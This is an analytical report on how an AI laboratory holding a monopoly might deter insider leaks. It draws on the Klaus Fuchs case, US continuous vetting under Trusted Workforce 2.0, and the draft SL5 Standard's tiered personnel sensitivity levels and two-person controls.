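# AI-enabled surveillance of a laboratory's own employees to deter leaks

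## Insiders, leaks and what closing the channel would mean

Organizations that depend on secrets monitor the people they trust with them. Governments check the finances, travel and contacts of officials who handle classified material, and companies log what their employees copy, print and send. Artificial intelligence makes this monitoring cheaper and much broader, because software can go through more records, computer activity and messages than any security office could read. The companies that build the most advanced AI have an obvious use for such tools, since rivals and foreign states want what their employees know.

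Leaks matter most to an AI monopolist, a laboratory or state that alone holds the most advanced AI and wants to keep it that way. One employee could end that monopoly with a leak. Whether surveillance could prevent this depends on what counts as a leak, what form the secret takes, and how much certainty the monopolist needs.

### Insiders and their motives

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or secrets. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts people who had such access in the past. The broader definition matters for a laboratory because an engineer who resigns still knows how the company trains its models, and the company can no longer see whom that engineer talks to.

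A leak is any unauthorized passing of secrets to outsiders, whatever the motive and whether or not it is deliberate. The definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* likewise covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. The insider channel is every route by which secrets leave through people with authorized access. It excludes hackers who break in without inside help and rivals who work out a technique for themselves, so a monopoly can end even if no insider ever leaks.

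Deliberate leaks fall into four cases.

- **Espionage** is passing secrets to a foreign state. The state does not always make the first approach. DISA's *Insider Threat*, a training text from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered.
- **Theft for a rival or a new employer** is commercial. The insider sells secrets, or takes them along to the next job.
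- **Disclosure to the press** makes the secret public, so the laboratory at least learns that it has a leak. A spy's employer may not learn for years.
- **Whistleblowing** is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or sometimes a journalist. The law protects some of this, even where the employer would call it a leak.

Real cases do not always fit one category. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Officials described it as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that Alfozan was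 also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. If the charges are true, the case could be espionage, theft for a new employer or both. A monitoring program designed to detect only one of these might have looked for the wrong signs.

Leaks with different motives also do different amounts of harm to a monopolist. A newspaper story about a quarrel among executives embarrasses a laboratory but doesn't help anyone build a competing system, whereas the laboratory could lose its lead if an insider quietly passed a training method to a well-funded state.

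### What can leave, and by which route

The fullest account of what an AI laboratory has to protect is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND. It distinguishes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A laboratory can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, often in several of these at once. A training recipe may exist in a program, in an internal memo and in its developers' memories, so securing the program does not stop the developers from sharing what they know.

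| What leaves | Typical route | Does it pass through a system the laboratory can monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying very large files from secured servers | Yes |
| Code | Copying from a repository, or reading and remembering it | The access and the copying, yes; the remembering, no |
| Documents and messages | Email, upload, printing, a photograph of the screen | Mostly, but not a photograph taken on a private phone |
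| Overheard talk | A meeting, a phone call, a hidden recorder | No, unless the laboratory also monitors its rooms and calls |
| Knowledge in a person's head | A conversation outside work, or a new job | No |

The lower rows of the table matter partly because some valuable secrets are small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at their 2025 workshop thought it was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same experts ranked human intelligence as the most pressing category of threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, and elicitation, which is drawing secrets out of someone in ordinary conversation. Elicitation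 is especially difficult for a monitoring program because the person who leaks may not know it.

Even where secrets pass through a computer, broad access can make monitoring hard. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and people familiar with its practices told reporters that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI responded in the same AsiaOne report that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

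A monopolist would have to protect both its weights and its insights, because they help a thief in different ways. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, with no further research. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it, but it can then improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model. That comparison would shift if AI did most of the research, since a thief who copied the weights would also have the AI that does the research.

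### Four aims of monitoring

People who argue about employee surveillance often run together four different aims.

Prevention means stopping a secret from getting out, as when a server blocks the copying of a file or a security officer withdraws someone's access before that person acts. Detection in progress means noticing a leak early enough to interrupt it. This is realistic for a bulk copy of model weights, which takes time and generates traffic, but almost hopeless for a remark made over dinner. Attribution means identifying the leaker afterwards. Deterrence depends on the prospect of attribution, because would-be leakers hold back when they expect to be identified and punished.

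The same log of computer activity can serve all of these purposes, which is probably why people confuse them. A laboratory that can trace any leaked memo to its source can attribute leaks, but it deters them only as far as its staff fear the consequences, so it may have less control over leaks than it believes. Someone who plans to be abroad before the investigators arrive may feel little fear, and deterrence cannot work on a person who does not realize that a friendly stranger is collecting secrets.

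Identifying a leaker does not recover the secret, but an ordinary firm can often tolerate that. It can dismiss the culprit, sue the competitor that received the material, and perhaps win damages or a court order against its use. It loses some profit but stays in business. A monopolist gains much less from identifying the culprit, because it valued being the only holder of the secret and no longer is. If the recipient is a foreign state, no court will stop it from using a leaked training method. A monopolist therefore needs to prevent leaks, or deter them strongly enough to have the same effect.

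### Why a monopolist would care, and why its staff might shrink

No laboratory has a monopoly on AI today, and some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns came away with the impression that their managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. A laboratory that pulled clear of its rivals would have far more to lose from leaks, because a lead in AI can consist of a small amount of information that took a great deal of work to produce. According to the RAND study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival who obtained two years of such improvements, and could apply them, would need only about a ninth of the computing power to do the same work.

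The lead would also attract the strongest attackers. The top category on RAND's scale is an operation equivalent to about 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The most capable states reserve such operations for a handful of priorities, and a sole holder of the most advanced AI should expect to be one of them. Even a system that meets the matching standard of defense, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly be said to thwart only most of these operations.

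Such a laboratory might come to employ few people. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, the laboratory needs humans mainly to choose directions, check the work and hold authority over it. Security is a second reason to shrink, because the risk of losing an insight rises with the number of employees who work with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentation, which limits each person to the secrets their work requires, the central principle of their scheme. A laboratory that no longer needs hundreds of researchers has a reason to stop showing them its secrets. This is a projection, and it is uncertain how far staff numbers will fall. A small staff might be easier to watch, but each member might know more, and everyone who left would take some knowledge with them.

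### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with a security clearance who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain in 1933, helped end that monopoly. According to British government historians in *What's the Context?* (2020), he received clearance to work on the British bomb project from 1941 and joined its American counterpart, the Manhattan Project, in 1943. Carr and McGehee judge in *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb, the plutonium design he helped develop at the Los Alamos laboratory.

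Fuchs mostly gave away knowledge of the kind in the bottom row of the table. In his signed statement of January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he called passing on the principle of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done". He also said his last handover was in February or March 1949, about eight years after he was first cleared.

American intelligence analysts named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated that forecast five days before the first Soviet test in 1949 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The four-year error doesn't measure how much the spies achieved, because the analysts had also underestimated Soviet uranium supplies, and their method made no allowance for the help of German scientists or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Historians still disagree about how much time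 espionage saved. John Earl Haynes, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, holds that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, but did so much faster and more cheaply because of espionage. However, uranium supply largely set the pace of the Soviet program, and its scientists redid much of the work themselves. Fuchs estimated that he had saved them at least a year.

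Klaus Fuchs was identified too late to keep the bomb design from the Soviet Union. *Highlights of the AFSA [redacted] Project* (1950), an internal memo by American codebreakers, dates his identification to August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, and credits Soviet messages sent in 1944. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Two other Los Alamos spies escaped punishment. The decrypted cables exposed Theodore Hall, but the government could not prosecute him without revealing its codebreaking, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a US Energy Department history. The FBI learned about Oscar Seborer, a fourth spy at the laboratory, in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union.

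The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to official figures in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Many of the leakers were careless, like the contractor who left a classified file at a train station. Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* notes that the project caught 1,500 minor offenders but missed the major spies. Yet officials were confident in 1944 that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to a newly declassified page of the project's internal history cited in Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014).

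### When the channel counts as closed

The number of leakers caught is therefore a poor measure of success. A monopolist needs a stricter test, under which the insider channel counts as closed only if the chance of *any* serious leak over the whole period of the monopoly is small. A leak is serious if it would let a capable recipient make up a substantial part of the lead. Gossip would not do this, and neither would a trick that rivals will find on their own within weeks.

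The words "any" and "whole period" do most of the work. Suppose that $N$ people hold serious secrets, that each has the same chance $p$ of leaking one in a given year, independently of the others, and that the monopoly has to last $T$ years. The chance of at least one serious leak is then

$$1-(1-p)^{NT}.$$

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a laboratory has 1,000 people and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious leak. Almost everyone is loyal, yet the chance of at least one serious leak over five years is about 39%. Reducing that to 5% would require a yearly chance per person of about one in 100,000. The number of people, $N$, also has to include former employees for as long as what they know stays valuable. The calculation treats each person's chance of leaking as independent, which is a simplification, since one recruiter may approach several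 people or one grievance may motivate a whole team.

How small the risk should be is a judgment about the stakes, and 5% is only an example. Checking whether a laboratory has met such a target is harder than setting it. If each employee had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, a staff of 1,000 would produce one a century on average, so several years without one would be almost no evidence that the laboratory had reached that level.

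## Continuous vetting of cleared staff under Trusted Workforce 2.0

The US government currently uses continuous vetting to judge whether the millions of people with access to its secrets can still be trusted. It runs repeated automated checks of records about their lives outside work, such as arrests, debts and foreign travel. A laboratory trying to reduce each employee's chance of leaking to one in 100,000 a year would have good reason to copy this method. How much it would help depends on how many would-be leakers leave a trace in such records, and how soon.

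### One check every five or ten years

Under the old system, the government investigated people when they first needed a clearance, then again every ten years for Secret access or every five for Top Secret, according to Vergun, in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article for a job board, cites a 2017 government document that put the Top Secret interval at six years instead of five because of a backlog. Between investigations, security officers depended mostly on what people reported about themselves and what colleagues noticed. Someone with a Secret clearance who fell into serious debt a month after passing an investigation was not due for another for almost ten years.

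The schedule also produced more work than the investigators could do. The backlog was about 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In March 2018 the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal personnel vetting, began the reform known as Trusted Workforce 2.0. The council now judges the reform against four goals. Only one concerns risk, and the others are faster hiring, less waste and a better experience for the people being vetted. Much of what the reform has achieved is therefore faster hiring, which has little bearing on whether the people hired will leak.

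### The rules that authorize the checks

Executive Order 12968 has required periodic reinvestigation of cleared employees since 1995. A 2017 amendment also required continuous evaluation, under standards set by the Director of National Intelligence. The main standard, Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6), dates from 2018 and requires agencies to run automated record checks on cleared people for as long as they remain eligible for access.

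Continuous evaluation at first supplemented the reinvestigation, whereas continuous vetting is broader and replaces it. GAO defines continuous vetting as a combination of automated checks of public and government data, information from the person's own agency, and investigations that an event or the passage of time can trigger. According to a fact sheet that Jones cites, the intelligence director's office and the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, agreed in February 2020 to treat enrollment in an adequate continuous vetting program as compliance with the reinvestigation requirement. Officials could then retire the reinvestigation through guidance, without repealing the requirement or needing a new presidential order.

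Other directives in the same series govern the rest of the process. According to Comply Defense's glossary entry *Security Executive Agent*, SEAD 3 covers what cleared people must report, SEAD 4 sets the criteria for deciding who may have access, and SEAD 5 sets the rules for using publicly available social media posts. SEAD 5 does not cover private messages.

### One engineer's path through the system

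In RAND's outline of the clearance process, enrollment in continuous vetting is the final step, after a conditional job offer, a background investigation and a decision that the person is eligible. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance at a defense contractor, for example, has to sign releases for the record checks but otherwise does little. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's vetting, runs the checks. Under guidance from DCSA (2026), contractor staff must also submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance.

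DCSA began continuous vetting with records of crime and terrorism. According to a DCSA information sheet (2022), the next stage would add records of suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. The last column of the table has gaps because of the nature of the records.

| Records | What might raise an alert | What would probably escape |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal databases | An arrest or a warrant | A crime that nobody has reported |
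| Terrorism databases | A match with a known suspect | Sympathy that has not led to any recorded act |
| Financial databases | Large unpaid debts, suspicious transactions | Cash, or money that someone else holds abroad |
| Foreign travel records | A trip the engineer did not report | A meeting at home or online |
| Public records | A bankruptcy or a court judgment | Anything that never reached a court or a public office |

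One source of criminal records is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps people's fingerprints on file and reports later arrests. It does not yet cover all contractors. DCSA is adding them in phases, starting with those whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and defense contractors.

Suppose the engineer stops paying several bills. *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, from the same job board, gives the example of an alert for debts over $20,000 that have gone unpaid for more than 120 days. Such an alert arrives at least four months after the first missed payment, and it may surprise the engineer, who might not know about the debt.

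DCSA staff then assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. A record may belong to someone with a similar name, or describe a problem the engineer has already reported. Cleared staff still have a duty to report under continuous vetting, and Jones points out that officials view an alert differently if the person had disclosed the problem first.

If the alert proves valid, investigators gather facts that might explain it, such as how the debt arose and whether the engineer has begun to repay it. Some agencies conduct a full reinvestigation only at this stage. The Energy Department told NISPPAC that it does so only when it cannot resolve an alert or a self-report.

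Adjudicators then decide whether the engineer keeps access. They apply the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. They have to weigh the person's conduct as a whole, so a problem under one guideline doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The financial guideline, for example, allows for debts caused by illness or job loss if the person has acted responsibly. Adjudicators resolve any remaining doubt against the person.

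DCSA can then uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance. Contractor staff have procedural protections before a revocation, beginning with a written statement of reasons. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviews these statements, and in one year it rejected 90 of 1,024 as factually or legally inaccurate. Its director told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure includes many people with nothing against them, so it does not give the engineer's odds, but someone with a debt and a credible repayment plan would often keep the clearance.

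Even an alert that is resolved in the employee's favor can cause harm while it is open. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. An employee with an open alert keeps access to classified information unless the agency suspends the clearance.

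So far, AI's role in this process has been to make small, routine judgments. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for very small decisions and then passing the results to a human. A separate service, eVetting, applies fixed rules to approve cases with no issues or only minor ones. Both mainly speed up the cases of people who look safe, which leaves adjudicators more time for the rest.

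### How often an alert contains something new

The most detailed public figures on alerts are five years old. In slides for contractors, DCSA (2021) counted 44,000 valid alerts about 16,000 people, mostly concerning crime and money. It classed 19,000 of the alerts as actionable, with the note "43% not previously known". This probably means that 43% of valid alerts contained information new to the agency, since 19,000 is 43% of 44,000 and the council's later charts use "actionable" for alerts with new information. In the other 57%, the person or somebody else had already reported the problem. DCSA did not publish how many alerts it rejected as invalid, so the share that prove valid is unknown.

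The number of alerts per person is nearly as uncertain. If the 16,000 people came from all 3.6 million Defense Department clearance holders then in the program, about 0.4% of them had a valid alert. If they came only from the 975,000 contractor staff, the share was 1.6%. The same slides give an alert rate of 6% without defining it. A later council report that Jones cites gives a better figure of 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 employees would receive about 45 a year, which is manageable. The laboratory's rate could differ, since an AI company's staff may have fewer debts and arrests than the federal workforce, or more foreign travel.

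Agencies also differ in what they count as an alert. According to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO testimony to Congress by Czyz (2026), alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. Jones estimated from the bars of a later council chart, which has no printed values, that alerts peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter and then fell to around 50,000. Yet the Department of Homeland Security alone reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter, so it must count much rawer signals than the council does. The department classed 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and took 13 days on average to review one.

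DCSA has also reported that continuous vetting finds problems seven years and one month earlier for Secret clearances and two years and seven months earlier for Top Secret. These figures measure the time left until the person's next reinvestigation would have begun, so they equal the real gain only where nobody would have reported the problem in the meantime. The Top Secret figure is about half the five-year interval between reinvestigations, as expected if problems arose at random times and the checks detected them immediately. DCSA (2020) gave identical figures fifteen months earlier, when far fewer people were in the program, and the agency may not have recalculated them.

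Still, the gain can be large in a particular case. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* gives an example from William Lietzau, then DCSA's director. A criminal check found a warrant for attempted murder over an incident the day before, and the police made an arrest. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Lietzau also described a terrorism alert that came three days after someone's enrollment. Neither case was a leak. The council's quarterly reports don't state how many leaks were prevented or how many alerts end in the loss of a clearance, so the public evidence shows that the program detects trouble, but not that it detects leakers.

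### The program in mid-2026

The Performance Accountability Council's latest available *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covers April to June 2026, the third quarter of the fiscal year. At the end of June, DCSA retired its reinvestigation products, with a few exceptions. Agencies had already almost stopped requesting them, scheduling 73 that quarter compared with 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025.

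Enrollment is growing but behind schedule. The table gives the council's percentages for the whole vetted workforce and for public trust staff, whose misconduct could damage confidence in the government but would not affect national security.

| Share in continuous vetting | FY2025 Q4 | FY2026 Q1 | FY2026 Q2 | FY2026 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vetted workforce | 72% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Public trust staff | 27% | 34% | 35% | 54% |

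The council had planned to enroll all public trust staff by September 2025. It plans to open the program to low-risk staff by September 2027 and to cover the full workforce by September 2028. According to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, the entire national security workforce had moved to continuous vetting by the end of 2022, so these gaps matter less for protecting secrets than they seem to.

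Even so, the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on risk management "Poor", the second lowest of five grades. It had lowered the grade from "Fair" one quarter earlier, saying that agencies were adopting the reform too slowly. By the third quarter it was blaming delays in improving continuous vetting itself. Those delays do affect people who hold secrets, who remain at an intermediate stage of the program, known as 1.5. The council does not expect to move them to the full version, 2.0, until fiscal year 2028, according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

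The supplement also shows that alerts arrived faster than people could resolve them. The number of pending cases in which investigators had to follow up an alert tripled during the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Together with a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, this reversed a long decline in DCSA's total caseload. The size of the reversal is unclear because the supplement puts the total at more than 152,000 cases and the main report at 121,000, and the council does not explain the difference. Automation has made it much easier to generate alerts than to resolve them, since a computer can compare millions of names with a database overnight but a person still has to find out why, for example, someone owes money.

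### The delayed computer system

The improvements depend on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that the Defense Department has been developing since 2016 and originally expected to finish in 2019. DCSA paused the work in early 2024 after missing several targets, and now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal year 2027. Czyz testified that the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal year 2024, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because DCSA has not analyzed the schedule's risks or identified which tasks would delay all the others. The whole reform was due to finish in fiscal year 2026 but is now due by the end of fiscal year 2028.

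Continuous vetting runs on the older systems in the meantime. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said delays to NBIS had disrupted their use of continuous vetting. Intruders breached the older systems in 2015 and compromised the Office of Personnel Management's vetting records on more than 22 million people. A laboratory that compiled a list of which employees are in debt or have relatives abroad would also have to protect it, because the list would be very useful to a foreign service looking for someone to recruit.

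GAO's survey is the best evidence of what users of the reform think of it. It covered 45 agencies that together employ about 80% of federal personnel, and a representative sample of 626 contractors. About 51% of the agencies said their ability to manage risk had improved at least somewhat, 27% saw no change and 9% said it had become somewhat worse. Among contractors, an estimated 22% reported improvement and 45% no change. Agencies said the main benefit was access to timely information about their staff, mostly through continuous vetting. However, the risk question was about hiring new personnel, and the answers are opinions, so they do not show whether the reform caught any leakers or would have.

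Some official numbers also deserve caution. The director of DCSA confirmed to GAO in 2025 that some enrolled people were not undergoing continuous vetting. In a separate review, GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it examined was unreliable and 86% of the data on processing times was inaccurate. These findings don't cover alerts, but the data came from the same agencies through a similar reporting process.

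### What records can reveal about a future leaker

Record checks work best on problems that an institution has already recorded. They can reveal an arrest, a bankruptcy, a large overdue debt or an undeclared trip abroad within days or months, where the old system might have taken years. This is useful against some leakers, such as those who offer secrets for sale because of money problems. Their debts may well be on file before they make the offer, and early help might remove the motive.

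The SEAD 4 guidelines cover much more than the databases contain. Allegiance is the first guideline, but creditors and courts don't record it. DCSA's 2021 chart of why contractor staff lost or failed to get clearances lists criminal conduct, finances, personal conduct, drugs and alcohol. It omits foreign influence and allegiance, the concerns closest to espionage, though it may show only the most common reasons.

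Political conviction leaves no trace of this kind unless the person acts on it in public. A physicist who gives secrets away out of belief, as Klaus Fuchs did, may have no debts, arrests or unexplained income. Resentment is just as hard to see from outside. An engineer who feels cheated of recognition for a discovery may complain to colleagues for months, and a manager might notice, but the complaints would not appear in a credit report. The full program does include information from the person's own agency. That information could cover such complaints, but it still depends on people reporting them.

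A secret approach by a foreign service is harder still to detect, because the service can plan around the checks. It can meet its contact at home or online, pay later or through a third party, and choose someone with a clean record. Kyzer (2026) warns in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that foreign adversaries now exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships. Engineers in this industry hear from recruiters all the time, so one more message looks ordinary. The contact with a Saudi royal that reporters described in the case of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan would not by itself have set off the kind of alert listed in the table.

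A rough calculation shows how much the checks would have to achieve for a monopolist. Let $p$ be an employee's yearly chance of causing a serious leak without them, $c$ the share of would-be leakers whose trouble appears in some record beforehand, and $d$ the share of those people whom the employer removes in time. The chance that remains is

$$p(1-cd).$$

No published study of continuous vetting estimates $c$, the share of future leakers whom the records expose, or $d$, the share of those on whom the employer acts in time. If both were one half, the risk per person would fall by a quarter. For the imagined laboratory with 1,000 staff and a yearly risk of one in 10,000 each, the chance of a serious leak over five years would drop from 39% to about 31%. Reducing it to 5% would require $cd$ to be about 0.9, for example with $c$ and $d$ both at roughly 95%. The formula leaves out any deterrent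 effect, and the checks may also discourage some risky people from applying. But a value of $c$ near 95% is very hard to believe, because the records largely miss ideological conviction, resentment and covert recruitment.

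## Vetting and tiered access at a private AI laboratory

A private laboratory can't vet its staff as thoroughly as the US government can. For example, it has no right to see border records or banks' reports of suspicious transactions. However, it controls its own buildings and computers, so it can restrict what each employee could leak. Private security schemes therefore combine weaker vetting with tighter limits on access.

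Those limits can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. If compartmentation meant that only 100 of the imagined laboratory's 1,000 people knew serious secrets, the chance of a serious leak over five years would fall from about 39% to about 5%, even if nobody became more loyal. The real gain would be smaller, because foreign recruiters would concentrate on those 100, and people who had moved to other work would still remember what they knew.

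### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme of this kind in detail. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The group has in mind a laboratory that has almost fully automated its AI research, the stage at which a monopoly would be most valuable. The acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

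Under the draft, a laboratory gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. The level depends on the position's access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models the laboratory has decided need SL5 protection.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
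| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Closer than SenL-3 | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges two-person approval |
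| SenL-5 | Interviews, as for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for government clearance applicants. Employees at every level fill it in, and the laboratory checks their answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. These intervals are much shorter than the five or ten years the government used to allow. But the interval at SenL-5 is only five months shorter than at SenL-1, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from the interviews, the monitoring and the rules on working in pairs.

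*The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, a separate document from November 2025, contains many of the details, including the criteria for adjudication, the monitoring techniques and the thresholds at which a warning leads to action. Luis Cosio of the task force, posting on the forum Hacker News as luiscosio, described the framework as a practical clearance system that starts from a laboratory's assets. The laboratory labels its weights, training data, evaluation sets and other assets by sensitivity, and each label determines who may use the asset, where it can run and what the laboratory must log. How strict the scheme is in practice would depend heavily on the thresholds, since a laboratory could suspend someone's access over one unreported foreign contact or wait for a pattern.

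### Two-person rules and escorts

Dual authorization means an action goes ahead only if two authorized people approve it. Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations involving covered models, and at least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. A laboratory can enforce the rule technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The rule exists partly because private vetting may fail to catch a sophisticated spy.

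The rule is attractive because it can make theft much less likely. Suppose a laboratory has ten custodians, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. If any of them could do it alone, the yearly chance that at least one was willing would be about one in 1,000. If theft required two, there would be 45 possible pairs, each with a one in 100 million chance that both were willing, so the yearly chance that at least one pair was willing would be about one in 2.2 million.

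This assumes that the two decisions are independent, but a competent spy service would try to link them, perhaps by recruiting one custodian and using that person to find another. If having one corrupt custodian raised the chance that each of the others was corrupt to one in 100, the yearly risk could rise about a hundredfold, to as much as one in 22,000. A corrupt custodian could also trick an honest one into approving a harmful request. NIST, the US standards agency whose catalog of security controls the draft builds on, suggests rotating people through these duties to make collusion harder.

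The draft applies similar rules to rooms. Staff can use the SL5 network only inside "Red Zones", shielded rooms without wireless devices and normally without windows. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting vendors and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the laboratory logs what they do.

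Read literally, this would be very hard to operate. A researcher who uses the SL5 network every day would need either a daily escort or the highest clearance. The laboratory would have to pay for many escorts or clear many researchers to SenL-5, and the latter would undo much of the benefit of keeping that group small.

### A researcher, a technician and a weight custodian

Suppose a laboratory applied the draft to three employees. Thiergart and colleagues link only the lowest and highest levels to kinds of role, so the middle two placements are illustrative.

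The **researcher** designs training methods and might be at SenL-3. The laboratory checks the researcher's disclosure form, requires reports of foreign contacts and restricts outside work. The researcher has no direct access to the covered models' weights, which sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network that runs only code the laboratory has tested and signed. The enclave's outgoing connection is deliberately too slow to copy the weights through. The researcher uses the rest of the SL5 network from a Red Zone, with an escort.

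A **data-center technician**, who replaces faulty hardware, might be at SenL-4 because physical access to the machines creates opportunities for theft and sabotage. The laboratory interviews the technician and several references, and the technician reports travel plans in advance. Someone at SenL-5 escorts the technician during every repair in a Red Zone.

The **weight custodian** is at SenL-5. The custodian goes through the same kind of interviews as the technician, but the laboratory repeats the screening every 13 months and closely monitors the custodian's work on compartmented systems. The custodian may enter a Red Zone without an escort but can't be there alone, and can't perform a critical operation on the weights without a second person's approval. Some restrictions continue after the custodian leaves the company.

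The custodian gets the closest scrutiny but may know little about how the laboratory trained the model. The researcher gets less scrutiny but may remember methods that would help a rival for years, and splitting a key or slowing a connection doesn't protect those methods. Thiergart and colleagues count research that would help an adversary build a comparable model among the assets to protect, so a laboratory could place the researcher at a higher level. But if it did that for most researchers, the top level would no longer be a small group.

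### Whether private vetting can be enough

The draft presents its levels as the strongest version of government clearances that a private laboratory could feasibly run. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is strong enough against a capable state, which is the first uncertainty they list. They suggest that a laboratory may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. They also don't know how to screen foreign citizens and staff at overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring they propose is feasible under California and Illinois state law.

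In the web version of the SL5 Task Force's standard (2026, updated in June), *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to vet people who may enter a Weight Enclave unescorted. The government could use its own powers to investigate and adjudicate, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new law. Alternatively, the laboratory could use the sensitivity levels without the government, though shared intelligence would help it greatly. The task force calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

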